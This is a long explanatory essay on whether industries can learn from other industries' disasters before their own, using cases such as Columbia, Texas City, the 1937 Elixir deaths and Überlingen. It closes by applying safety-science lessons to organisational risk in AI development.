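# Can a field learn from another field's disaster before having its own?

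## What counts as learning from another field's disaster

Many industries have tightened their safety practices only after a disaster of their own, even though other industries had already had similar disasters and published detailed reports on them. Safety science and research on how organisations and governments learn are the fields for studying whether a field can learn earlier, from another field's disaster.

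Two American accidents, two years apart, show what one field could learn from another's disaster. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and breached the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing from military or intelligence cameras, according to *Learning from Columbia accident investigation*, a briefing from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Managers refused. They had decided that the foam strike was a maintenance issue, partly because earlier strikes had caused no serious trouble. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours while none flowed out. Instruments gave false readings, the tower overflowed, and the vapour exploded near a group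 of office trailers, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Eight days earlier, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery had warned in its own business plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's managers had been reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries, much as NASA's managers had been reassured by the safe return of earlier shuttles hit by foam.

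The Columbia shuttle and Texas City refinery accidents had unrelated physical causes, but the organisations involved were alike, and investigators in both cases studied those organisations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which convened within two hours of the accident under NASA's own procedures, gave budgets, schedule pressure and stifled dissent as much weight as the foam that struck the shuttle. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, then modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia board's.

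Each field had also looked to the other for good practice, which suggests that a good reputation is a poor guide to whom to copy. The Columbia board consulted experts on "apparently reliable enterprises", including petrochemical plants. Berger, who directed the chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, had toured the Kennedy Space Center not long before Columbia's last launch and was impressed by its management systems.

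### Terms

A field is an industry or technical community with its own firms, experts and regulators, such as civil aviation, oil refining or AI development. A major accident is an unintended event with many deaths or comparable damage, large enough to make people question the whole field. Examples are the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, for the chemical industry, and Chernobyl two years later for nuclear power. Deciding which accidents qualify takes some judgement. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia killed fewer people than the Texas City refinery explosion, but the Columbia board regarded it as a turning point that called for a new public debate about human spaceflight. Texas City prompted no comparable debate about whether to refine oil.

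A precursor is an earlier, smaller event with some of the same causes as a later accident. Anderson (2010) notes in *Managing information* that the London Underground had recorded some 800 fires before the 1987 fire at King's Cross station, which killed 31 people. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), some people count only the events immediately before an accident, while others include changes in an organisation's culture. The narrower definition is safer because, after an accident, almost any organisation's culture seems to have been getting worse.

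A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. On the first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off the tank and happened to miss the orbiter. Many near misses are also precursors, but a precursor can itself do a lot of damage, as when a pipe failure at Texas City in 2004 cost $30 million. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that people in aviation readily picture a near miss as two aircraft almost colliding. A younger field has to decide what counts as a near miss before anyone can report one.

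Vicarious learning means changing one's practice because of what happened to someone else. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from the European safety and reliability association ESReDA, counts an analysis as learning only if someone acts on it.

Same-sector transfer passes a lesson between firms or countries within one field. Civil aviation and Europe's process industries run shared accident databases for this purpose. Cross-sector transfer passes a lesson from one field to another. ESReDA considers this inherently difficult because the receivers must translate the event to their own setting after much of the context has been lost. An anticipatory reform is a safety change that a field makes before its first major accident, whatever the source of the idea.

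Distance between fields is only part of the difficulty, though, because a lesson can fail to spread even within one company. In 2000 BP had a large fire and two other serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Three of its engineers, including the process safety manager at its Texas City refinery, published the main lessons in 2004. The most important was that the number of days lost to injury is a poor measure of the risk of a fire or explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that when Texas City exploded the next year, a number of BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the Grangemouth incidents or their lessons.

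### Three kinds of lesson

How widely a lesson applies depends on what it is about. The narrowest kind is a fact about a component. The shuttle Challenger was destroyed in January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas burned through two O-rings, the seals in a joint of one booster rocket. Anyone who flies that booster needs to know that the seals can fail, but the fact is no use to a refinery, which has no such joint. Facts like this are useful in another field only if it uses similar parts, and even closely related groups miss them. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* gives an example from the Royal Air Force, which lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006. Nobody had considered what earlier fuel leaks on its Harrier and Tornado jets implied for the Nimrod, although the designs were similar.

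A design principle applies more widely. Berger describes how chemical engineers came to accept in the 1970s that people make roughly one error in every hundred operations, and more in an emergency, and began to design around those errors. For example, if the feed tank holds no more than the reactor's maximum charge, an operator cannot overcharge the reactor. The same idea applies wherever a person can put too much of something into a system, but somebody has to notice that their own system has an equivalent of the feed tank. Even in chemical plants, the principle has limits, because parts fail and operators override safeguards.

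The broadest kind of lesson concerns how an organisation handles bad news. During Columbia's flight, managers in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was damaged before they would authorise the photographs that could have proved it. In safety work, the people who want to proceed must usually show that it is safe. In *Self evaluation tool*, four process safety specialists, one of them from BP, turned this and other findings into questions for refineries and chemical plants. They ask whether a person with worrying news must "prove it is unsafe", and whether the message softens as it moves up the management chain. The paper cautions that plants should not apply the questions unchanged, because NASA's experience might not fit them.

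The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that organisational lessons are the most worth applying in other fields, because technical causes vary widely between catastrophes while organisational failures can be very similar. That seems right, but such lessons are so broad that people can agree with them without having learned them. Hardly any manager would disagree, for example, that bad news should reach the top. NASA had this lesson from its own Challenger disaster, yet the Columbia board found much the same failings 17 years later. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, saw many of the same problems behind the troubled 2024 flight of the Starliner capsule (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, February 2026).

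### Four tests

It is easy to claim after the fact that one field learned from another. A case counts as learning before a field's own disaster only if it passes four tests. The chemical industry's use of lessons from the Columbia disaster is a useful case for trying out these tests because the people involved left a clear account of what they did.

**The source accident happened in another field.** Spaceflight and oil refining have different firms, experts and regulators, so oil refining's borrowing from the Columbia accident meets this criterion. Borrowing from Grangemouth or Texas City would not. Some disasters lead to both same-sector and cross-sector transfer. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, according to ESReDA, several industries reviewed how natural hazards could affect their installations. This was same-sector transfer for nuclear operators and cross-sector transfer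 for chemical plants.

**The receiving field had not yet had its own major accident.** The chemical and petroleum industries' use of the Columbia findings does not meet this condition. They had already had Flixborough, Bhopal and Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where 165 of the 226 people on board died in 1988, and this history affected how they read the findings. AIChE's *Building Process Safety Culture ToolKit* describes how the group that studied the board's report recognised its own industry's disasters in it almost immediately. A field without such accidents would have had less to recognise, so examples from experienced industries are weak evidence about inexperienced ones.

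**Documents show that the first accident caused the change.** Resemblance is weak evidence, because two fields can arrive at the same reform separately. A document that names the earlier case as a model is much stronger evidence. In August 2005 Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, urged BP to set up an independent safety panel and cited the Columbia board as one of the models for it. The panel was to include experts from aviation, space exploration, nuclear energy and the undersea navy, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005). This is documented transfer between sectors, though it came after BP's own explosion.

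The political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that "lessons learned" reports are often "fantasy documents", which officials produce to prove that they have done something (abstract reproduced in Hudson, *Fantasy documents*). He also separates policy change from policy learning, a distinction that Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, considers central to Birkland's work. Legislators can change the law abruptly after a disaster without studying it. The Society Pages gives the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a major example. Documents offered as evidence of learning therefore need to do more than mention the disaster in a preface; they need to show what people learned from it and what they changed as a result.

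**The change lasted and plausibly reduced risk.** A plausible reduction is the most we can ask for, because major accidents are too rare for a fall in their number to show quickly whether the change worked. Lasting change is still hard to achieve. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, found that identifying a lesson is fairly straightforward but learning it is much harder. People can also learn the wrong thing, and Birkland (2009) asks whether governments making policy after large disasters drew the "correct" lessons.

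Formal follow-up gives only partial evidence of learning. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reported that 25 of the 26 Texas City recommendations had been closed by April 2025. That is good evidence that an industry acted after its own accident, but much weaker evidence of how far the danger fell. There is less evidence for the Columbia toolkit. AIChE reports that a range of chemical and petroleum companies have used it, but gives no measure of its effect. Its developers began meeting after the Columbia report came out in 2003 and introduced the finished tools in November 2005, seven months after Texas City.

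### Three views

The question matters now for AI developers because they may still have time to learn from other fields before having a disaster of their own. As of December 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have had serious incidents but no accident comparable to Bhopal or Chernobyl. Anything they adopt now from aviation, nuclear power or the chemical industry would be an anticipatory reform.

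One view is that fields are unlikely to learn from another field's disaster because they reform only after accidents of their own. Deverell surveys research in which crises create opportunities for policy change, including work by the management scholars Fiol and Lyles, who claim there is "considerable evidence" that some kind of crisis is necessary for deeper learning. On this view, a field may already have the information before its first disaster but lack the pressure to reform.

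The opposing view is that disasters share causes, so lessons from one field can apply in another. It draws on the sociologist Barry Turner, who divided disasters into stages. *Tough Love*, by Whitehead, Jun and Waterson, summarises one stage, the incubation period, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed. If very different organisations go through the same stages, which Toft and Reynolds call organisational isomorphism, then one field can study another's incubation period while its own is still under way.

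The remaining view is that a field's own small failures are a more trustworthy source of lessons than another field's disasters. Near misses offer what Anderson calls "free" information, which doesn't have to be adapted from another setting. They are also far more common than catastrophes. ESReDA concedes, however, that a small event may not win enough goodwill inside an organisation to justify a large change.

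The three views disagree about whether a field, before its first disaster, lacks the will to act, knowledge that others already have, or attention to its own warnings. Each view also implies a different historical record. If fields need their own disasters, very few cases should pass all four tests. If disasters in different fields share causes and the lessons carry over, a fair number of cases should pass, most of them about organisation and design. If fields learn mostly from small failures, the documents should show that many apparent cases of borrowing followed a scare in the field itself.

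## The case that fields reform only after their own accidents

A field can know a great deal about preventing disasters and still change little until it has one. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer, was promoting process safety well before Bhopal. Yet according to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bhopal forced the chemical industry to ask whether its strategies could prevent a major disaster.

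Industries wait partly out of self-interest. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, observe that practical concern for safety usually follows events in one's own company or industry, because these bring heavy losses and may bring new demands from regulators. A disaster in another industry threatens a firm with neither. Researchers have also described a political mechanism, in which an accident prompts a government to act after warnings have failed to, and a psychological one, in which people find reasons why someone else's accident does not apply to them.

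### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an accident that changes what a government pays attention to. John Kingdon, whose work in the 1980s made the idea well known, described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems that worry people, the proposals that specialists have ready, and the politics of the moment. A law becomes possible when the streams meet, and a sudden accident can bring them together. Birkland later defined a focusing event more strictly, as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or points to worse harm to come, where the harm falls on a particular place or group and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public.

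Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. *The US FDA at a Crossroads* calls it a "truism" of American food and drug law that little changes without a large disaster, and adds that Congress responds most readily when the victims are children. Both works discuss the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. There is a good record of what did and did not change after the deaths that preceded it.

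By 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to replace a weak law from 1906. They could act against a drug with a false label, but they could not stop the sale of a lethal drug if its label was accurate. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a new bill that June. The FDA put together an exhibition, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors", of harmful and useless products it could not act against under the existing law. Drug manufacturers fought the bill, as did publishers worried about advertising revenue and apple growers worried about limits on insecticide residues. By 1937 Congress still had not passed it.

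In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, but the law did not require toxicity tests. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

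*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists onto the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize the medicine because the company had called it an "elixir", which implies a solution in alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

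Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, wrote *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* five months after the Act passed. Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for the addition of a section on new drugs, which required a manufacturer to send the government evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The manufacturer could then sell the drug after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture objected or needed more time.

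None of the earlier versions had gone so far. The drafters had set out to improve an agency that policed products already on sale, and Cavers thought a general licensing system would have been politically impossible. He also thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed an earlier version. The deaths therefore led Congress to adopt, at least for new drugs, a kind of control that the reformers had considered unattainable.

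It is less clear that the deaths broke the deadlock. Cavers wrote that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass, and the main fights continued after the deaths much as before. In March 1938 Congress left food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties had little power to deter, as the makers of proprietary medicines wanted. On 1 June the House passed a version with a court-review clause that the apple growers had sought. The Secretary of Agriculture had warned that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that clause. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened the clause.

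The public did not seem to be following the bill closely either. Cavers complained that the press had largely ignored it for five years, and suspected that few people knew there was a new law. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, gives the deaths a larger role and says they hastened the final vote. Both had ties to the reformers. But they agree about the new-drug section, where the case for a focusing event is much stronger than for the Act as a whole.

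Reform also depended on people who were ready to use the deaths to argue for it. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, publicly argued that the disaster showed the need for an adequate law. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the agency, credits the book with documenting how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

Campbell's statement also contains evidence that a field's own casualties may not be enough to bring reform. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had killed people by damaging their livers. Congress had not acted on these harms, though they came from the same industry under the same law. Birkland's definition suggests why. The Elixir killed its victims within about two months, and investigators could trace every death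 to one company's product, while the other drugs did their damage gradually. A disaster in another field is also less likely to prompt reform, because its victims and their representatives have no particular reason to press for change in this one.

### Distancing

Politics explains why a legislature waits, but not why managers who could change their own plant without asking anyone would leave it as it is. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods offer an explanation based on a fire at a large factory that made high-technology products.

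A fire broke out in a clean room, where filters keep dust away from the product, while workers were doing maintenance on a processing machine. Safety systems detected the fire, cut off the flow of chemicals to the machine and put the fire out. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, but the managers, safety officers and workers who considered the fire concentrated on how it differed from their own situation. They pointed to differences, some real and some imaginary, in the place, the people, the organisation and the circumstances. As a result, they took a narrow view of the fire and saw few lessons in it for anyone else.

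They lost a warning that did little damage. A fire that goes out on its own can prompt questions about every other machine that handles reactive chemicals during maintenance, and about what would happen if the automatic shut-off failed. Once people treat the fire as a problem with one machine and one crew, they see no need to ask those questions.

Cook and Woods call this habit distancing through differencing. It is hard to argue with because every accident does differ in some way from one's own situation. A reviewer has to ask whether the difference would have prevented the accident. By that test, a refinery can ignore the Challenger findings about O-rings, but not the ones about how managers treated worried engineers. The clean-room fire is a single case, so it cannot show how common distancing is. Still, if people can distance themselves from a fire inside their own organisation, they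 will find it much easier with a disaster in another industry, where nearly every surface detail is different. An accident in one's own field removes most of these excuses, as Bhopal and Piper Alpha had done for the chemical engineers who read the Columbia report.

### A law that waits for casualties

The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial space launches in the United States and can set rules to protect people on the ground. But it has to wait before regulating the safety of the people on board, because in 2004 Congress barred it from writing most rules on spacecraft design or operation for that purpose. Supporters call this the "learning period". Passengers fly at their own risk, after the operator has told them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

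There are two main exceptions. The FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice if, on a licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflight, it has caused a serious or fatal injury or contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of causing one. The exceptions therefore cover close calls on these flights, but not the loss of Columbia, which was a government vehicle, or anything that happened in an airliner or a refinery.

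Congress first imposed the bar for eight years and has extended it repeatedly. The extension it passed in May 2024 runs until 1 January 2028. An earlier one, passed in November 2015, extended the bar to 2023. About a year before that, in October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked part of the tail too early, and he was killed. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the builder for failing to guard against the possibility that a single human error could destroy the vehicle, although chemical engineers had been designing around human error since the 1970s.

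The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which designs are safest, so early rules could lock in poor ones. But the law is weaker evidence that fields reform only after their own accidents than it first appears, because it restrains the regulator and leaves companies free to adopt any lessons they like from other fields. Congress would also have had little reason to forbid early rules if regulators never wrote them.

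### Hinton's warning

Some people now expect AI to follow the same course. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", and that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, gives the example of an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a long failure of power grids or of the world's financial system, and explains that Hinton does not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. Hinton thought the world could recover from such an attack, and that leaders other than President Trump would then take notice.

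This is a forecast that a disaster is coming and that it might be enough to get governments to act. Hinton did not claim that they need one to act. In an interview later that month, reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said "we still have a lot of things we could do" to prevent human extinction, a much worse possibility, but that people were putting far too little effort into working out how. This complaint about a lack of will fits the view that fields wait for their own accidents, but he would have little reason to make it if he thought waiting was inevitable.

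### The accidents that did not happen

The main weakness of this view is that people choose its examples from memorable cases, in which a reform followed a disaster. When a field reforms early and no accident happens, there is usually no story to tell, and nobody can be sure that the reform prevented an accident.

Studying only the fields that had accidents could make early reform look rarer than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 fields share a hazard. Forty reform early, and four of those have a major accident anyway. The other sixty wait. Thirty of them have a major accident, and 27 of those thirty then reform. In total, 40 of the 67 reforms came before any major accident in the field. But a historian who studied only the 34 accidents would find that 30 of them, or 88 per cent, happened in fields that had not reformed, and that reform nearly always followed. The historian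 could easily conclude that fields reform only after disasters.

Thalidomide is a rare case where an averted disaster is visible, because other countries sold the drug. The sedative caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia around 1960. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 Act with sparing the United States a similar disaster. In 1962 Congress passed a drug bill that was already pending, tightening American law after a disaster that had mostly happened abroad. The lesson came from within the same industry, which had already had the Elixir deaths, but the case shows that a disaster can prompt reform even when most of its victims are in other countries.

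Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that although prevented accidents may leave no trace, reforms do, because statutes and technical standards have dates whether or not anything goes wrong later. If early reform were common, historians should be able to find many examples. The 1938 Act also allows a comparison within a single field. The agency, the industry and most of the opponents were the same before and after the autumn of 1937, but the requirement to show safety before sale appeared only afterwards, and selective memory cannot explain that timing.

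This reply supports the claim that accidents speed up reform and change its content, but the claim that fields reform *only* after accidents needs much stronger support. A few well-documented reforms made before an accident would refute it, and the rules that biologists set for genetic engineering in the 1970s may be one example.

A fair sample would start from hazards instead of accidents. Researchers could take an accident that exposed a danger in one field, list the other fields that shared the danger at the time, and follow them all for the same number of years. For each field, they would record any reform and any major accident, and which came first. They could then compare how often fields reformed in the years before and after an accident of their own. The sample would have to include safety bills that failed with little notice, and disasters that led to no reform for years, such as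 the dinitrophenol poisonings.

Researchers testing whether reform follows major accidents would also need to define "major" in advance, using deaths and damage alone. People tend to call an accident major partly because of the reaction to it. If the researchers did the same, they would leave out disasters that nobody reacted to, and the claim would be partly true by definition.

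## The case that disasters share causes, so lessons travel

The knowledge a field needs may already exist elsewhere, even if most fields wait for their own accidents before they reform. Barry Turner made the best-known argument for this in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. According to *The Failure of Foresight* (2022), Turner studied 84 British accident inquiry reports from a ten-year period and concluded that failures in large technological systems are almost never chance events.

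Barry Turner argued that one person's error can rarely cause a disaster without time and the resources of a large organisation (quoted in Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023, *Barry Turner*). Organisations pass instructions, materials and information along set routes, and a mistake made near the centre follows the same routes and grows in an orderly way. If that is right, disasters in similar organisations should resemble one another, whatever the technology.

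### Turner's six stages

Turner's book divides a disaster into six stages. The Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London illustrates them, although it happened in October 1999, two decades after the book. Beale (2001), in *Recent Railway Industry Accidents*, describes it as one of seven rail accidents with lessons for chemical plants.

At the starting point, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions based on them. A railway, for example, relies on drivers to see red signals and stop.

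During the incubation period, which can last for years, people miss or misunderstand events that conflict with these beliefs. Signal 109 at Ladbroke Grove was among the signals most often passed at red in the country, and drivers knew it was hard to see. Two years before the Ladbroke Grove crash, a train passed red signals at Southall, also on the approach to a London terminus, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Legal problems then seriously delayed the Southall investigation and any lessons it might have had for the rest of the railway.

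Turner gave several reasons why people do not use such warnings. Rigid beliefs lead organisations to dismiss complaints from outsiders. A visible problem, which he called a decoy, can draw attention away from a worse one. BP's falling injury rate may have had this effect before the Texas City explosion. Rules can also fall out of date, so that nobody notices when people break them. And people are reluctant to fear the worst, even when things have begun to go wrong.

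Information also gets lost between people. In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, repeats a summary of Turner's reasons for this. Sometimes nobody has the information. Sometimes people note it without seeing what it means, hold separate pieces that nobody puts together, or keep bad news from senior managers. The information may also fit none of the organisation's categories.

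A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the precautions. At Ladbroke Grove, a commuter train passed the red signal. The onset follows immediately. In this case, the train hit a high-speed passenger train, fuel tanks ruptured, and 31 people died. During the next stage, rescue and salvage, people improvise and begin to understand what has happened. In the last stage, full cultural readjustment, investigators look back over the incubation period, and the organisation revises the beliefs and rules that failed.

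Turner was wary of how organisations handle this last stage. A disaster shows people which of the many possible dangers in a vague problem mattered, and their recommendations tend to address the problem as the disaster revealed it. A railway can fix signal 109 and still not know which of its other known problems will cause the next crash.

Later researchers have found similar histories behind very different disasters. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) discusses Turner's model in connection with Chernobyl, Challenger and Bhopal. *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents*, by researchers at the University of Bristol, compares Columbia, Texas City and the collapse of a pedestrian walkway at the port of Ramsgate, and finds significant similarities between the organisations before the accidents. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) adds the collapse of Barings Bank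 and the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, where people also missed or discounted warnings because of blind spots, denial of risk or the structure of the organisation.

### Four kinds of likeness

Turner's stages suggest why disasters resemble one another, but a manager also needs to know whose disasters to study. Toft and Reynolds (2005) address this in *General organisational learning*, a chapter of their book *Learning from Disasters*, by distinguishing four kinds of organisational isomorphism.

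Event isomorphism means that different events create the same danger. At Southall a train passed red signals. At Selby in 2001 a road vehicle slid down a bank onto the line and derailed a passenger train. Both events put a passenger train in the path of a freight train.

Cross-organisational isomorphism is the likeness between separate organisations in one industry, such as two airlines that fly the same aircraft.

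Common-mode isomorphism is the similarity between organisations in different industries that use the same materials, components or procedures. For example, a furniture shop and a hospital may both have seats filled with polyurethane foam, which gives off toxic smoke when it burns.

Self-isomorphism is the likeness between parts of one large organisation that do similar work, as BP's Grangemouth and Texas City refineries did.

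Cross-organisational isomorphism and self-isomorphism don't help a field that has to learn from outsiders. Common-mode isomorphism can link different fields, but only if they share materials or methods, and event isomorphism can link them only if they can arrive at the same danger. People who say that lessons travel usually mean broader lessons, such as how managers treat bad news. The argument that those lessons travel still rests mainly on Turner.

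Toft and Reynolds drew heavily on interviews to derive eight general factors that affect whether organisations learn. Isomorphism is only one. Two others, the emotional impact of a disaster and "safety by compulsion", are usually weaker after a disaster in another industry, which favours the view that fields wait for their own disaster before they learn. In the next chapter, *Specific organisational learning* (2005), they add seven narrower factors, including regulation, personnel and economics. Interviews are a good way to find out what people think helped or hindered them, but they cannot show how often a lesson from another industry changed anything.

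### Pipeline engineers and a mid-air collision

In *Finding the parallels*, Hayes and Maslen (2020) point out that safety researchers generally agree that lessons apply across industries, but had not studied how practitioners in one industry use a disaster from another. Hayes and Maslen held workshops on the mid-air collision at Überlingen for 43 gas pipeline engineers.

The collision happened at night over southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same height, under a controller in Zurich who was working alone while technicians did maintenance on the radar and telephone systems. The controller told the airliner to descend. Automatic collision-avoidance equipment then signalled the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended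 and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The engineers watched a video summary of the accident and then discussed it at length in small groups. They readily connected it to pipelines to make sense of what had happened and to think about their own work, and they drew on safety principles and other disasters they knew. Their lessons were consistent with those of aviation experts, although they concentrated on what mattered for their own jobs and did not cover every cause. Hayes and Maslen conclude that people can learn from the story of the accident without a prepared analysis of abstract causes.

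This is encouraging because it suggests that practitioners can do the translating that ESReDA considers so difficult. The engineers could easily have dismissed the case because it involved flight rather than pipelines, but they evidently did not. However, conditions were favourable because someone had chosen the accident, prepared the video and set aside the time, whereas the workers in Cook and Woods's factory had to make sense of a fire while doing their normal jobs. Gas pipelines had also already had fatal explosions, so these engineers were not learning before their field's first disaster.

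The findings cover what the engineers said in the workshops, but not whether anyone later changed a design, a procedure or a staffing rule. ESReDA's standard for learning requires someone to act on an analysis, so by that standard the workshops produced understanding that might lead to learning.

### Six lessons for AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI, a field that has not yet had its major accident. They name six lessons from past disasters that they say the field has not learned. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.

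| Lesson | Source disasters | Form in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger; Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety and neglect how people use the model |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush erodes safety margins | Chernobyl; the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies believe they are in a race and release test versions as infrastructure |
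| Organisations suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms and route findings through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl; cybersecurity incidents | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Designers push responsibility onto operators and users | Uber's test-car crash; Air France 447; Chernobyl | Companies put a "human in the loop" who takes the blame, and disclaim later harms |

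One source case is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a test that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss. Another is Chernobyl, where the plant put off a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could have power to meet their quotas. The late shift then faced a hazard it did not recognise.

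The evidence about AI is more uneven. One well-documented example is a healthcare model that used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. As an example of suppressed bad news, Kroll and colleagues cite former Meta employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. But the claims that companies are racing and that safety reviewers lack a veto describe the whole industry, and companies may differ a lot.

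Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is not so new that people must invent safety from scratch. They say ordinary software and hardware have long surprised their designers, and engineers have learned to manage this. Their main example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. If it exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Managers can usually override the limit, but they have to justify doing so.

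This shows that software companies can adopt a practice much like those in older high-hazard industries. They may not do so for every kind of harm, because an outage costs the company money, while many other harms fall on someone else. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may be necessary where preventing harm is against the company's interests. They also leave open whether an established method of hazard analysis will work for AI systems, which learn much of their behaviour from data instead of following written procedures. They decline to consider hypothetical future systems or AI as a disaster in itself, so their claim that existing safety science is adequate applies only to AI as part of a working organisation and does not address fears about the models themselves.

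### Hindsight and generality

Lessons like these may fit almost any accident. Beale advises chemical plants to define responsibilities clearly and learn from previous accidents, which few managers would dispute. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) lists organisational faults that recur in disasters, including cost-cutting, poor communication, poor training and conflicting priorities. An investigator could probably find most of them in a company that has never had a serious accident. Three of the six lessons for AI draw on the same accident, Chernobyl, so the six are not independent.

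The sociologist Charles Perrow, best known for his theory that some technologies make accidents inevitable, called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not. Suppose that nine in ten companies were rushing before their disasters. Rushing would be no use as a warning sign if nine in ten companies that never have a disaster are rushing too. Newer research that uses more cases still has this problem if all the cases are failures. *Problems in dealing with problems* analysed 54 British public inquiries from 1990 to 2020 to see how organisations fail to detect, interpret and act on problems, but these were also inquiries into failures.

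Turner warned that failures which are obvious in hindsight would not all have been obvious beforehand. Perrow thought that Toft and Reynolds's general scheme for learning made everything equally important. If so, a manager using it would have little idea where to begin.

The best reply is that a general lesson can lead to a specific question. "Safety should come before speed" applies to every company, but it leads to the question "Can the safety team stop a launch, and when did it last do so?" The answer differs between companies, and anyone with access can check it before an accident. The rules of site reliability engineering are specific in the same way. Studies of organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents also provide some of the successful cases that Perrow found missing. A lesson can be useful without predicting which company will fail, because a dangerous fault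 that is cheap to correct is worth correcting even if most companies would have avoided an accident without doing so.

That reply supports the claim that disasters share causes better than it supports the claim that lessons travel. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, found it disturbing that people had often known the cause of a disaster beforehand and done little about it, and Kroll and colleagues say much the same about the disasters they discuss. Turner's incubation period covers only warnings that people missed or misread. Another field's disaster can help with those by showing people what to look for, but it helps much less when someone understands the warning and is under pressure to meet a deadline. Choularton (2001) argues that organisations do learn from disasters, but that superficial learning is common and fundamental lessons are harder to learn. If one industry after another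 has repeated the same organisational mistakes, the causes are probably shared, but the lessons have mostly not passed between industries.

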